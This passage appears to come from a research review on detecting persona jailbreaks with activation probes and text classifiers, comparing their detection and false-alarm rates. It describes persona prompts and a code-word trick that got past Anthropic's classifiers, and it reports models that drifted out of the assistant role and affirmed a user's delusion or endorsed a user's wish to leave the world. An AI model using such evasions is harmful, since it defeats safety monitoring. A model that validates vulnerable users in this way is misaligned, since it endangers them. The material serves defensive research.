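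No internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had the highest AUROC, 0.962 on Llama 3, but caught only 17.4% of attacks there. On Llama 2, the perplexity filter caught more attacks than MTK, although its AUROC was 0.574 and MTK's was 0.935. About half of the filter's average detection rate came from one attack family, SAA, which combines a fixed template with an optimised suffix. The filter caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models.

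The detectors also miss most prompts from some families, which the averages don't show. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20%. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts when its measured FPR was 5.4%, and all of them when it was 7.6%. The SAA prompts share a template, so their scores are close together and a small change in the threshold moves nearly all of them across it. Persona jailbreaks built from one template could behave the same way.

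Detection also depends on the reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 600 reference prompts from one malicious source with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama 3, this raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100% and lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, it lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding persona prompts to a detector's examples may therefore improve detection of personas, but the developer would have to retest it on every other attack.

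### How many of the attacks use personas

One of the twelve families comes from *Do Anything Now* (2023), which collected prompts that people had shared online. At the 5% budget, MTK caught 96.3% of them on Llama 2, 93.8% on Llama 3 and Mistral, and 72.5% on Vicuna, with AUROCs from 0.936 to 0.985. These are among its best results, but the family has only 80 prompts, so the 95% interval around the Vicuna figure runs from about 62% to 81%. Tehabsim and colleagues give the full breakdown by family only for MTK at the 5% budget, so the result for these prompts at the strict 1% budget is missing.

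They also don't say how many of the 80 prompts assign a persona. The collection includes the "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian" prompt, which tells the model to stay in character, be amoral and never refuse. Counts from similar collections suggest that most jailbreak prompts use personas. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorted 448 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites by strategy. Of these, 141 used role-play and 218 asked the model to simulate a different AI, together 80% of the total. Another 37 mixed strategies. The role-play group includes some imagined scenarios without a defined character, so the share with a true persona is probably a little lower.

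*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found that all but two of the prompts in its collection relied on some kind of pretending, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) still lists role-play among the most common approaches. If the 80 prompts have a similar mix, roughly 60 of them assign a persona, so MTK's results on this family are the closest the November evaluation has to a persona benchmark.

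*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced MTK, tested internal detectors and a text-based one on prompts from the same source. The text-based detector, SelfDefend, asks a separate GPT model to judge the prompt. HSF is another detector that classifies prompts from their activations. The table gives AUROCs.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
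|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.943 | 0.937 |
| HSF | 0.876 | 0.739 | 0.931 | 0.865 |
| GradSafe | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.337 | 0.153 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.673 | 0.501 | 0.337 | 0.841 |
| SelfDefend (text judge) | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.890 |

MTK beat the text judge on every model, by two to six points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). The judge beat the other three internal detectors in all but one case. The judge's scores barely changed across models, as expected, because it reads the same prompt whichever model is under attack. Based on these figures, an internal detector may work on one model and fail on another.

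The AUROCs don't show how often the judge flags harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. With thresholds set to flag 5% of ordinary instructions, the judge flagged 55% of these prompts, while MTK flagged 2%. MTK had an advantage because its references included 200 harmless prompts from the same collection. When the judge received such examples too, its rate fell to 26%.

The MTK paper's scores for rival detectors should also be read with caution. It gives GradSafe an average AUROC of 0.380 across ten attacks on Vicuna, while Tehabsim and colleagues measured 0.806 across twelve attacks, using their own adaptation of GradSafe. That difference is far larger than MTK's lead over the text judge. The MTK paper also notes that even simple embedding-distance methods can detect hand-written jailbreaks such as DAN almost perfectly, so good scores on well-known persona prompts may be weak evidence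 of performance on new ones.

### A probe against Llama Guard, PromptGuard 2 and a judge

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. Fomin combined 18 public datasets into about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message. Fomin trained it on all datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The probe's AUROC was 0.912 on the left-out datasets, compared with above 0.99 on unseen examples from datasets it was trained on.

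The three main text-based baselines are PromptGuard 2, a small Meta classifier for jailbreaks and injected instructions; Llama Guard 3, a larger Meta classifier for harmful content; and Llama 3.1 8B, used as a judge that answers "safe" or "unsafe". With its default threshold, the probe caught 69.7% of direct harmful requests and 71.2% of jailbreaks, but it flagged 6.8% of harmless samples, more than any of the three baselines. Fomin therefore also set the probe's threshold to match each baseline's false positive rate.

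| Text-based detector | FPR of both | Direct harmful requests: text | Direct harmful requests: probe | Jailbreaks: text | Jailbreaks: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 45.8% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 62.7% |

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, PromptGuard 2 caught more than twice as many jailbreaks as the probe. At 3.0%, the probe caught nearly twice as many as Llama Guard 3, and at 4.4% it caught about as many as the judge. Llama Guard 3 was by far the best on direct harmful requests, which its makers trained it to detect.

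A fourth text classifier, ProtectAI Guard v2, caught 73.6% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 4.2%, while the probe caught only 62.7% at 4.4%. ProtectAI missed every direct harmful request, so it would need to be paired with another detector, but its result undermines the idea that probes have a general advantage on jailbreaks. Its score may have benefited from its training data, because its makers fine-tuned it on prompt-attack collections, some of which may overlap with the test set, whereas the probe was not trained on the dataset it was tested on.

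The jailbreak category contains about 2,000 attacks from WildJailbreak, which uses role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, and about 1,000 multilingual ones. Fomin doesn't report results for persona prompts separately. The probe's accuracy was 78.6% on WildJailbreak but only 55.8% on the multilingual attacks, so the combined figure probably understates how well the probe handled role-play. Reading the very last token before the reply, instead of the default position, raised accuracy on WildJailbreak to 85.7% but lowered it from 71.4% to 29.1% on one set of malicious emails.

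The harmless samples are also unlike chat traffic. They include Dolly instructions and Enron business emails. The probe raised almost no false alarms on the Dolly instructions at its default threshold, but it flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails. Detectors with the same overall false positive rate on this mix could have very different rates on real users' messages, especially requests for fiction.

Fomin gives one example that involves a persona. The prompt tells the model that it is ARIA, an AI from a parallel universe where information flows freely, and asks what ARIA would say about synthesising "energetic materials". A version of the probe scored this prompt 0.896 on a scale from 0 to 1. This version uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features that each ideally match one concept. A feature labelled "toxic roleplay" contributed most to the score, and features for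 dual-mode jailbreaks, chemicals and explosives, and persona role-play also contributed.

This shows that a probe trained only to separate attacks from harmless text can learn to use signs of a persona. The feature labels are rough, though, since the third-largest contribution came from a feature labeled as non-English text or encoding, and the prompt is in plain English. The persona is also explicit in the prompt, so a text classifier could pick up the same signs.

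Because Fomin reports the attacks each detector caught separately, the results don't show how many attacks only the probe caught. A probe with a lower TPR could still be worth adding if it catches attacks that the text classifier misses.

The choice of text classifier can matter as much as the choice between text and activations. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compares several text classifiers on one set of prompt attacks and reports F1 scores of 0.23 for PromptGuard, 0.54 for the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, 0.80 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 0.84 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as a judge with a carefully written prompt. Fomin's judge was an 8-billion-parameter model with a short prompt, and a stronger judge might well have beaten the probe.

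Text classifiers can also have very low false-positive rates. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), the false-positive rate on one harmless dataset was 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. A persona detector would have to compete with them at similarly low rates, where Fomin's probe did worst on jailbreaks.

### Text monitors over a whole conversation

All these comparisons judge one prompt at a time. Persona detectors should have more to offer when an attacker builds up a character over several turns, and one audit suggests that text monitors can fail badly there. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. One of the defences, a sequential monitor, scores each turn of a conversation and keeps a running total:

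*G*ᵢ = max(0, *G*ᵢ₋₁ + *ℓ*ᵢ)

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is positive if turn *i* looks more like part of an attack than a harmless conversation, and negative otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 4, an attack whose turns score 1, 1.5 and 2 sets off the alarm with a total of 4.5. A polite role-play whose turns score 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 ends with a total of 0.3.

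Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 four-turn conversations, of which 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor flagged 306 of those, a recall (TPR) of 12.11%. It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474 conversations, an FPR of 15.1%, so alarms were slightly more common when no jailbreak had succeeded. A model's alarm rate also had little relation to its jailbreak rate. Gemma 4 31B had the highest alarm rate, 26.8%, and a jailbreak rate of 21.0%, while DeepSeek-R1 32B had an alarm rate of 12.7% and a jailbreak rate of 75.7%.

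Their explanation is that each message in a role-play or persona attack is polite and looks harmless on its own. The harm comes from the framing that the messages build up together, so the scores for single turns stay low and the total stays near zero. By the time the framing is complete enough to score highly, the jailbreak has already happened.

The explanation is plausible, but the audit doesn't test it separately for personas. All the multi-turn attacks split a request across turns, and the audit doesn't compare those that use a character with those that don't. A keyword scorer rated half the conversations and a language model rated the other half, but the audit gives only the combined result. The original monitor's designers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark but had not specified a running-total rule, so Pratap and colleagues chose one.

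The 3,474 conversations used to calculate the FPR appear to be failed jailbreak attempts, not ordinary chats. The rate of false alarms on harmless users therefore remains unknown, and an operator might want to be alerted to failed attacks.

To label which jailbreaks had succeeded in the audit, Pratap and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 classify the model's responses, and human annotators checked a sample. A text classifier that reads the responses can therefore recognise many attacks that a monitor of the user's messages misses, but only after the model has written something harmful. A persona detector would be most useful if it gave a warning before then. The Assistant Axis gave an early signal in some of Lu and colleagues' conversations, but not reliably.

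Pratap and colleagues also tried a perplexity filter on 100 single-turn prompts, many of them persona prompts. Across six models and five thresholds, the filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. The attacks were fluent English with perplexity at or below that of harmless text, so no threshold would have separated the two.

### Detecting persona drift from text alone

Most people use the strongest models through a company's website or API, which doesn't give them the activations, but they can still look for a change of persona in the text. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool that does this for coding assistants, which can forget a user's instructions over a long session or invent agreements the user never made.

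The tool compares each user prompt with two lists of short sentences called anchors. Positive anchors describe good working habits, such as checking that a website is live after an update. Negative anchors describe mistakes, such as assuming the update worked. A text-embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tool measures how closely the prompt matches each anchor using cosine similarity. The score is:

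drift = (average similarity to the three closest positive anchors) − (average similarity to the three closest negative anchors)

The averages are weighted, but all weights start at 1. If a prompt's similarities are 0.48, 0.46 and 0.44 to the positive anchors and 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51 to the negative ones, the score is 0.46 − 0.52 = −0.06. This is below the threshold of −0.032, so the tool adds a warning to the assistant's context. The calculation resembles the one for a trait vector, with the anchors in place of the two sets of contrasting responses.

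The wording of the anchors had the largest effect. With abstract maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", the AUROC was 0.51 on 100 test prompts. Rewriting them as first-person descriptions of tasks, closer in form to what users type, raised it to 0.79, and a better embedding model raised it to 0.84. Wang then added ten anchors based on prompts that the tool had misclassified, which raised the AUROC to 0.92 on the same 100 prompts. Wang acknowledges that the last figure is not a fair estimate of performance on new prompts. In the paper's summary, Wang reports 0.83 for a separate test on real sessions, but writes in the main text that those results are still to come.

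In its current form, the tool is of little use for detecting persona jailbreaks. It scores what the user writes, so it can't detect whether the assistant has changed character in its replies. It also targets careless work habits rather than personas. Wang reports no TPR at a fixed FPR. Someone could write anchors for jailbreak personas, such as "I answer as a character who has no rules", but an attacker who introduced the character gradually might never write anything close to them. Wang acknowledges that reading activations has an advantage in such cases.

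Grading the assistant's replies might work better. A user without access to activations could have a judge model score each reply for a trait, as researchers do when they build trait vectors. This judge is the natural baseline for a trait vector, because both are meant to measure the same trait in the same response. A trait vector would take less compute, since the model computes its activations anyway, but it would need to be at least nearly as accurate as the judge to be worth using.

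### False alarms in a million conversations

In Tehabsim and colleagues' test, the best internal detector at the 1% budget was the linear probe on Llama 3, with a TPR of 41.6% and a measured FPR of 0.4%. Suppose a service runs this probe on one million conversations, of which 1,000 are attacks. The probe would catch 1,000 × 0.416 = 416 attacks, miss 584, and flag 999,000 × 0.004 = 3,996 harmless conversations. About 9% of its flags (416 of 4,412) would be correct.

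The 9% is uncertain because Tehabsim and colleagues' FPR of 0.4% comes from two false positives in 500 harmless messages. The 95% interval for the FPR runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%. At the lower end, nearly half of the flags would be right, and at the upper end, fewer than 3% would be. The researchers also measured the FPR on single messages, so the rate for whole conversations would probably be higher.

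In Fomin's results, PromptGuard 2 and the probe both have an FPR of 0.4%, so on the same assumptions each would raise 3,996 false alarms. PromptGuard 2 would catch 485 of the 1,000 attacks and the probe would catch 204. About 11% of PromptGuard 2's flags would therefore be correct, compared with about 5% of the probe's.

With so many false alarms, an operator could hardly block every flagged user, but could use the flag to trigger a slower second check. For half of the flags to be correct at a TPR of 41.6%, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.04%, or one harmless conversation in 2,400. At that rate, a test on 500 harmless messages would produce 0.2 false alarms on average, too few to reliably distinguish the detector from one with an FPR several times higher. Measuring the rate reliably would take tens of thousands of harmless conversations.

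## False alarms on harmless conversations

A detector that uses a persona direction raises a false alarm when something other than an attack moves the model's reading too far along that direction. In open models, both the topic of the conversation and the user's language do this. Conversations about personal troubles or AI consciousness move the reading far from the default assistant, and in Qwen 3 32B, conversations in every language tested other than English start below a threshold calibrated on English. Nobody appears to have published how often a persona detector would flag harmless users.

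### Drift with no attacker present

Lu and colleagues measured the effect of topic using simulated conversations in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each domain they wrote five fictional users, such as a graduate student who turns to a chatbot late at night when no therapist is available, and a language model invented 20 topics per user. This gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the user, and Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered without a system prompt.

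Coding and writing conversations mostly stayed within the default assistant's range on the Assistant Axis. Therapy-like and philosophical ones ended up much lower for every model and simulated user. Llama drifted most in philosophy and least in writing, while Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices. A threshold that works for one model's harmless conversations may therefore not work for another's.

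The simulated users may have caused more drift than real ones would, because they were told that the purpose of the exercise was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. But the coding and writing users had the same instructions and caused little drift, so the instructions alone can't explain the difference between domains. A bigger limitation for building a detector is that Lu and colleagues plotted the average reading at each turn, while a false-positive rate depends on how widely single conversations spread around that average.

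They also used a text-embedding model to turn each of 15,000 user messages into a list of numbers, and a regression on those numbers to predict the projection of the language model's next reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection, depending on the language model, but only 10% of the variance in how far the projection had moved since the previous reply. The language model's position therefore depends mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on its position a turn earlier.

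Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the projection high. It fell when users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience is like, asked for a specific authorial voice, or confided something painful. None of these is suspicious, and asking for a specific voice is normal for a novelist.

A detector that flags any departure from the default would flag some harmless conversations because of their subject. Its score would also partly duplicate information in the text, since a small text model given only the user's message can predict more than half of the score's variation. The detector would be useful only if persona jailbreaks lowered its score well below that of a conversation about grief, and Lu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

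Even a small share of such conversations could produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 1,000 are attacks and 20,000 are about personal troubles or AI consciousness. If the detector catches every attack, flags a quarter of those 20,000 and makes no other mistakes, it raises 5,000 false alarms, and only one flag in six is correct. The 20,000 and the quarter are invented, but any real detector would do far worse on the other conversations.

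### Why some of these alarms are worth having

Some conversations that drift without an attacker still turn harmful. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that family members were worried. The projection fell as the user kept pressing, and Qwen eventually told them, "You're touching the edges of something real". In another, a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience grew increasingly isolated. Qwen promised to stay forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In a conversation with Llama, a simulated user became attached to the model, and Llama endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

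An alarm in any of these conversations would correctly indicate that the model had stopped behaving as its developer intended, even though no one had jailbroken it. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations with activation capping, the models' replies hedged about AI consciousness, suggested talking to other people, and treated the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress.

An alarm's value depends on how the operator responds to it. Capping the activations, or passing the conversation to a model with better safeguards, does little harm to an innocent user. Blocking the account or sending the transcript to a misuse team would penalise people for being upset. An operator could use one threshold for the milder responses, and require a much stricter threshold and further evidence before treating a conversation as suspected misuse.

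These few conversations were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often drift leads to harm. A model that scores low while discussing a bereavement may simply be responding well. Distance from the default correlated only moderately with harmful answers in the two-turn test, so many drift alarms would be false.

### Long coding sessions

Coding help looked safe in Lu and colleagues' experiment, but their conversations ran to 15 turns at most, and coding agents can work for hundreds. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI and tested whether the model's manner changes over them.

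Researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated personal question, such as its favourite programming language, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the assistant's manner). For example, a model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but choose Python and explain why after a long session. For comparison, the researchers asked the model the same questions after filler text of the same length.

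In a test using one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drop often appeared by the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily with length. Content from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be real work in the context rather than anything specific to one user's history.

Ding and colleagues' evidence comes from text. They didn't read activations, and they don't claim that any internal persona changed. Their questions are also about the model itself, one of the subjects that lower the reading on the Assistant Axis. A detector might raise no alarm while a programmer asks for bug fixes, then raise one at a casual personal question that wouldn't have triggered it in a fresh chat. Operators should include long sessions in the harmless conversations they use to set a threshold.

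### Users who write in other languages

Researchers nearly always build persona directions from English text. Yoo and colleagues built an Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B, using translations of 30 of Lu and colleagues' roles and 50 of their questions. The smaller set seems adequate, since its English axis has a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

The axes for the 30 other languages have cosine similarities to the English axis ranging from 0.378 (Swahili) to 0.911 (Spanish), with an average of 0.743. The axes from two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs 0.886, so random variation explains little of the difference from English. A language's similarity to English tends to rise with its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Chinese is the main exception, with plenty of web text but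 a similarity of only 0.621, perhaps because Qwen's developer is Chinese and trained the model's character differently in Chinese.

Yoo and colleagues also projected each language's default replies onto the English axis. The averages for all 30 languages were below the English capping minimum, and languages with less web text tended to be further below it. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B showed the same relationship between web text and position on the axis.

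If an operator used that minimum as an alarm threshold, the average harmless reply in each of the 30 languages would set it off. It would also flag roughly half of ordinary English replies. A more realistic operator would choose a lower threshold, for example one that flags 1% of harmless English replies. If readings follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every language, that threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the English average. The false-positive rate elsewhere then depends on how far the language's own average lies below the English one:

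| Average reading in the user's language | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Same as English | 1% |
| 1 standard deviation below English | 9% |
| 2 standard deviations below English | 37% |
| 3 standard deviations below English | 75% |

Yoo and colleagues report averages but not the spread of individual replies, so it is unclear which row applies to which language. If 95% of replies are in English and 5% are in a language in the 37% row, the overall false-alarm rate is 2.8%, but about two-thirds of the false alarms come from the 5%. An operator who checked only the overall rate could easily miss this.

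The choice of axis also affects behaviour slightly. In nine languages, a persona jailbreak got harmful help from Qwen 2.1 percentage points more often when steering away from the assistant used the language's own axis rather than the English axis.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Probes trained on labelled attacks can also raise false alarms because they may learn how harmful prompts are usually phrased instead of what makes them harmful. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this on probes that read the last token of a prompt. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy on prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84% to 100% on the same data, mostly above 95%.

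This comparison shows that the test is easy, but not that probes and word counts rely on the same features. A more direct experiment changed the meaning of the harmful prompts but kept their form. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should not flag the new prompts. GPT-4o then reworded these harmless prompts to remove the original form. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that the probes flagged.

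| Model | Source of the prompts | Harmless words, original form | Harmless words, new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The content was harmless in both columns, so the probes were mostly detecting the form of the prompt. Single words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process. Relying on form also makes probes miss harmful prompts. A probe for Llama 3.1 70B, trained on a different harmful dataset, was 99.4% accurate on the kind of data it was trained on but caught only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench.

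The rewrites are often odd English that few users would type, and little in the probes' training discouraged them from relying on a prompt's form. Their harmless examples came from general instruction collections, so the form of a harmful prompt was a reliable clue. Better construction helps. Llorente-Saguer's best direction caught most harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, even though a third of his harmless prompts looked dangerous.

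A signal that needs no training can fail in the same way. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) measures how uncertain a model is about the next token as it reads a prompt. It applies the model's final output step directly to a middle layer's activations, which gives a probability for every possible next token, and computes the entropy of those probabilities. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely and low when one dominates. The paper's best-performing score for Llama 3.1 8B is the fraction of steps through the prompt at which entropy falls.

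This score had an average AUROC of 0.941 in Llama when harmful requests were mixed with everyday prompts. With JailbreakBench's harmless prompts on sensitive subjects instead, the average fell to 0.348. It fell from 0.941 to 0.347 in Qwen and from 0.759 to 0.436 in Gemma. In all three models, the score now usually ranked the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. One of the harmless prompts is a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief, the sort of request a persona detector would also have to let through.

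Nikolenko and colleagues call the drop a diagnostic finding, not a failure, because most real prompts are routine. That is a fair point about averages, but the sensitive prompts are the ones operators need help with. The experiment's harmful prompts are plain requests, so it doesn't test persona jailbreaks either. Prompt length may explain part of the score, and the paper lists a comparison with length as future work.

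### Ways to reduce the false alarms

A detector could measure movement towards a harmful character instead of distance from the default. There is no obvious reason why a sympathetic listener or a mystic would score high on an "evil" trait vector. The vector should also separate an angelic persona from a demonic one. Su and colleagues found that the "evil" score was higher when the model's answers were more evil.

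Those were models fine-tuned on evil answers, and Su and colleagues didn't measure the reading in therapy-like or philosophical conversations. A villain's monologue in a novel would probably still score high, because the vector comes from text in which the model talks like a villain. An "evil" vector would also miss some harmful personas, such as Qwen's devoted companion, which encouraged isolation by being affectionate.

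Changing the direction doesn't clearly solve the language problem either. Yoo and colleagues also used the trait-vector method to build vectors for the assistant character. These matched their English version better than the axes did, with an average similarity of 0.918 in languages with the most web text and 0.713 in those with the least. But the average projection fell from 47.0 to 20.3 between those groups, so a single threshold would still affect the two groups differently.

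An operator could address this directly by collecting harmless replies in each language and setting each language's threshold to flag the same share of them. This would probably lower the detection rate in languages with little web text. Yoo and colleagues measured how far successful persona jailbreaks moved Qwen from its default state in each language, as a fraction of the typical size of an activation. The distance was 0.080 in languages with the most web text, 0.072 in the middle group and 0.057 in those with the least. Each estimate covers only two or three languages and the error ranges overlap, but if the estimates are right, the shift a threshold must detect is nearly 30% smaller in the last group than in the first. Earlier research found that jailbreaks also succeed more often in languages with little web text.

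Calibration also requires many harmless conversations in every language, and a service may not have enough in Burmese or Javanese. The threshold should match the language of the reply, because a user can mix languages. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen often answered in English when the persona prompt was in English and the request was in another language.

Setting a separate threshold for each language doesn't correct for topic. A similar correction for topic would predict the reading from the user's latest message and flag only replies that fall well below the prediction. If the message explains 53% to 77% of the variation in readings, the remaining spread is 48% to 69% as wide as before, so the threshold could be tighter. But a persona prompt is itself a user message, so the correction would predict a low reading for it and might cancel the signal it was meant to reveal. The correction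 might work better in later turns, when the questions are bland and the model is still in character, but nobody appears to have tried it.

Another option is to raise an alarm only if a separate detector also finds harmful content. In the earlier example, a content detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would cut the 5,000 false alarms to about 50, as long as the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated. That is plausible for conversations about grief or in Swahili, which lower the persona reading without resembling a crime, but much less plausible for a crime novelist's request, which could set off both detectors.

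The content signal may also carry over between languages better than the persona reading does. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) covers 14 languages and finds that a refusal direction taken from English text can be used to switch off refusals in the others almost perfectly. However, this is evidence about controlling a model, not detecting harm, and Yoo and colleagues cite other research in which an English refusal signal worked poorly in four African languages.

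A probe like those in Wang and colleagues' experiments would be a poor choice for the second detector. When they asked the same models whether a prompt was safe, the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate on four standard datasets. Those datasets didn't include the harmless rewrites or XSTest, so the result doesn't show that a model acting as judge would avoid the probes' false alarms.

The second detector would also need to read the model's reply, because a filter that reads only prompts would cancel correct alarms in cases like the tax evader's, where only the answer is harmful. But a good classifier that reads replies might catch those attacks without using activations.

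## Probes in production at AI companies

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all use activation probes on live traffic. The probes they have described are meant to detect harmful content, mainly about chemical and biological weapons or hacking, rather than changes in the model's character. They show that a company can monitor activations at scale with little compute, but they are only indirect evidence about personas. Such a probe should catch a persona jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, but there is no reason to expect it to flag a character who writes propaganda.

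### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's earlier safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, used one text classifier for the user's message and another for the model's reply. Attackers got past it with code words. For example, if a prompt told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", the reply classifier, which didn't receive the prompt, could label the reply harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt. It resisted attacks better but used 50% more compute.

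The final system has two stages. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every token. If its score passes a threshold, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange too. The system then decides on a weighted sum of the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system on a month of production traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of those exchanges, and the system refused 0.05% of queries overall. Because attacks are so rare, a probe with this threshold would refuse mostly harmless requests if it were used alone.

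In its announcement, Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries for the system with the probe, down 87% from the original system's 0.38%. The paper defines the figure as the share of all queries refused, so it includes any real attacks. The paper also reports that Anthropic's own version of the original system refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is only about a third. A two-stage system that used only text classifiers refused 0.036%, less than the system with the probe.

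The probe's clearest benefit is that it saves compute. The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier and an eighth of the compute of the text-only cascade, where a small language model read everything and used 77% of the total. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token beyond the model's own work, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe also sends 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive stage, instead of roughly 10%.

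To test the system, Anthropic offered attackers up to $35,000 to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that gets answers to all eight.

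Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't show that the probe made the system safer, because attackers would have found 1.7 on average at the text-only cascade's discovery rate. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the text-only cascade that the paid attackers had missed. The result still suggests that Anthropic cut the cost by a factor of eight without a large loss of robustness. The paper doesn't separate persona attacks from other attempts.

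### The probe against text classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues also used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming to compare a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with their text classifiers. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and gave each one both sides of the exchange. This makes the comparison fairer than most between probes and text classifiers, although it covers only weapons questions.

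The probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller text classifier and almost as few as the one built from Haiku 4.5, but it wrongly flagged more scientific requests. The best detector combined the probe with the Haiku classifier. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of the two text classifiers, so the probe seems to pick up something the text classifiers miss. The researchers chose the weights for the combination on the test data, which slightly inflates its results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

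Fomin's probe caught less than half as many jailbreaks as PromptGuard 2 at a strict threshold. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, let through about 1.4% of attacks. Anthropic trained it on a large set of examples from one narrow subject, labeled by a strong text classifier. The probe reads every layer of the model, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. Persona detectors usually read one layer near the middle, so they may be giving up accuracy.

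### A probe trained to ignore the opening

Anthropic's method of training probes has a side effect that matters for personas. Each training exchange has a single label, but the probe has to judge the text before it is complete. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph.

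Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a weight that grows exponentially with the probe's score there. If three successive scores are −2, −2 and 3, the weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%, so training depends almost entirely on the third position and barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. Like He and colleagues, they also average the scores over windows of 16 tokens.

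Persona jailbreaks often open with a paragraph of this kind. A message that casts the model as a disgraced chemist could lead to a short story or to a synthesis route, and the method lets the probe hold off on flagging the message until it is clear which. This is sensible for a content detector because it avoids flagging novelists. A persona detector would ideally react to the assigned role itself, before the model writes anything harmful, so a developer couldn't build one by copying this method unchanged.

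### Long inputs at Google DeepMind

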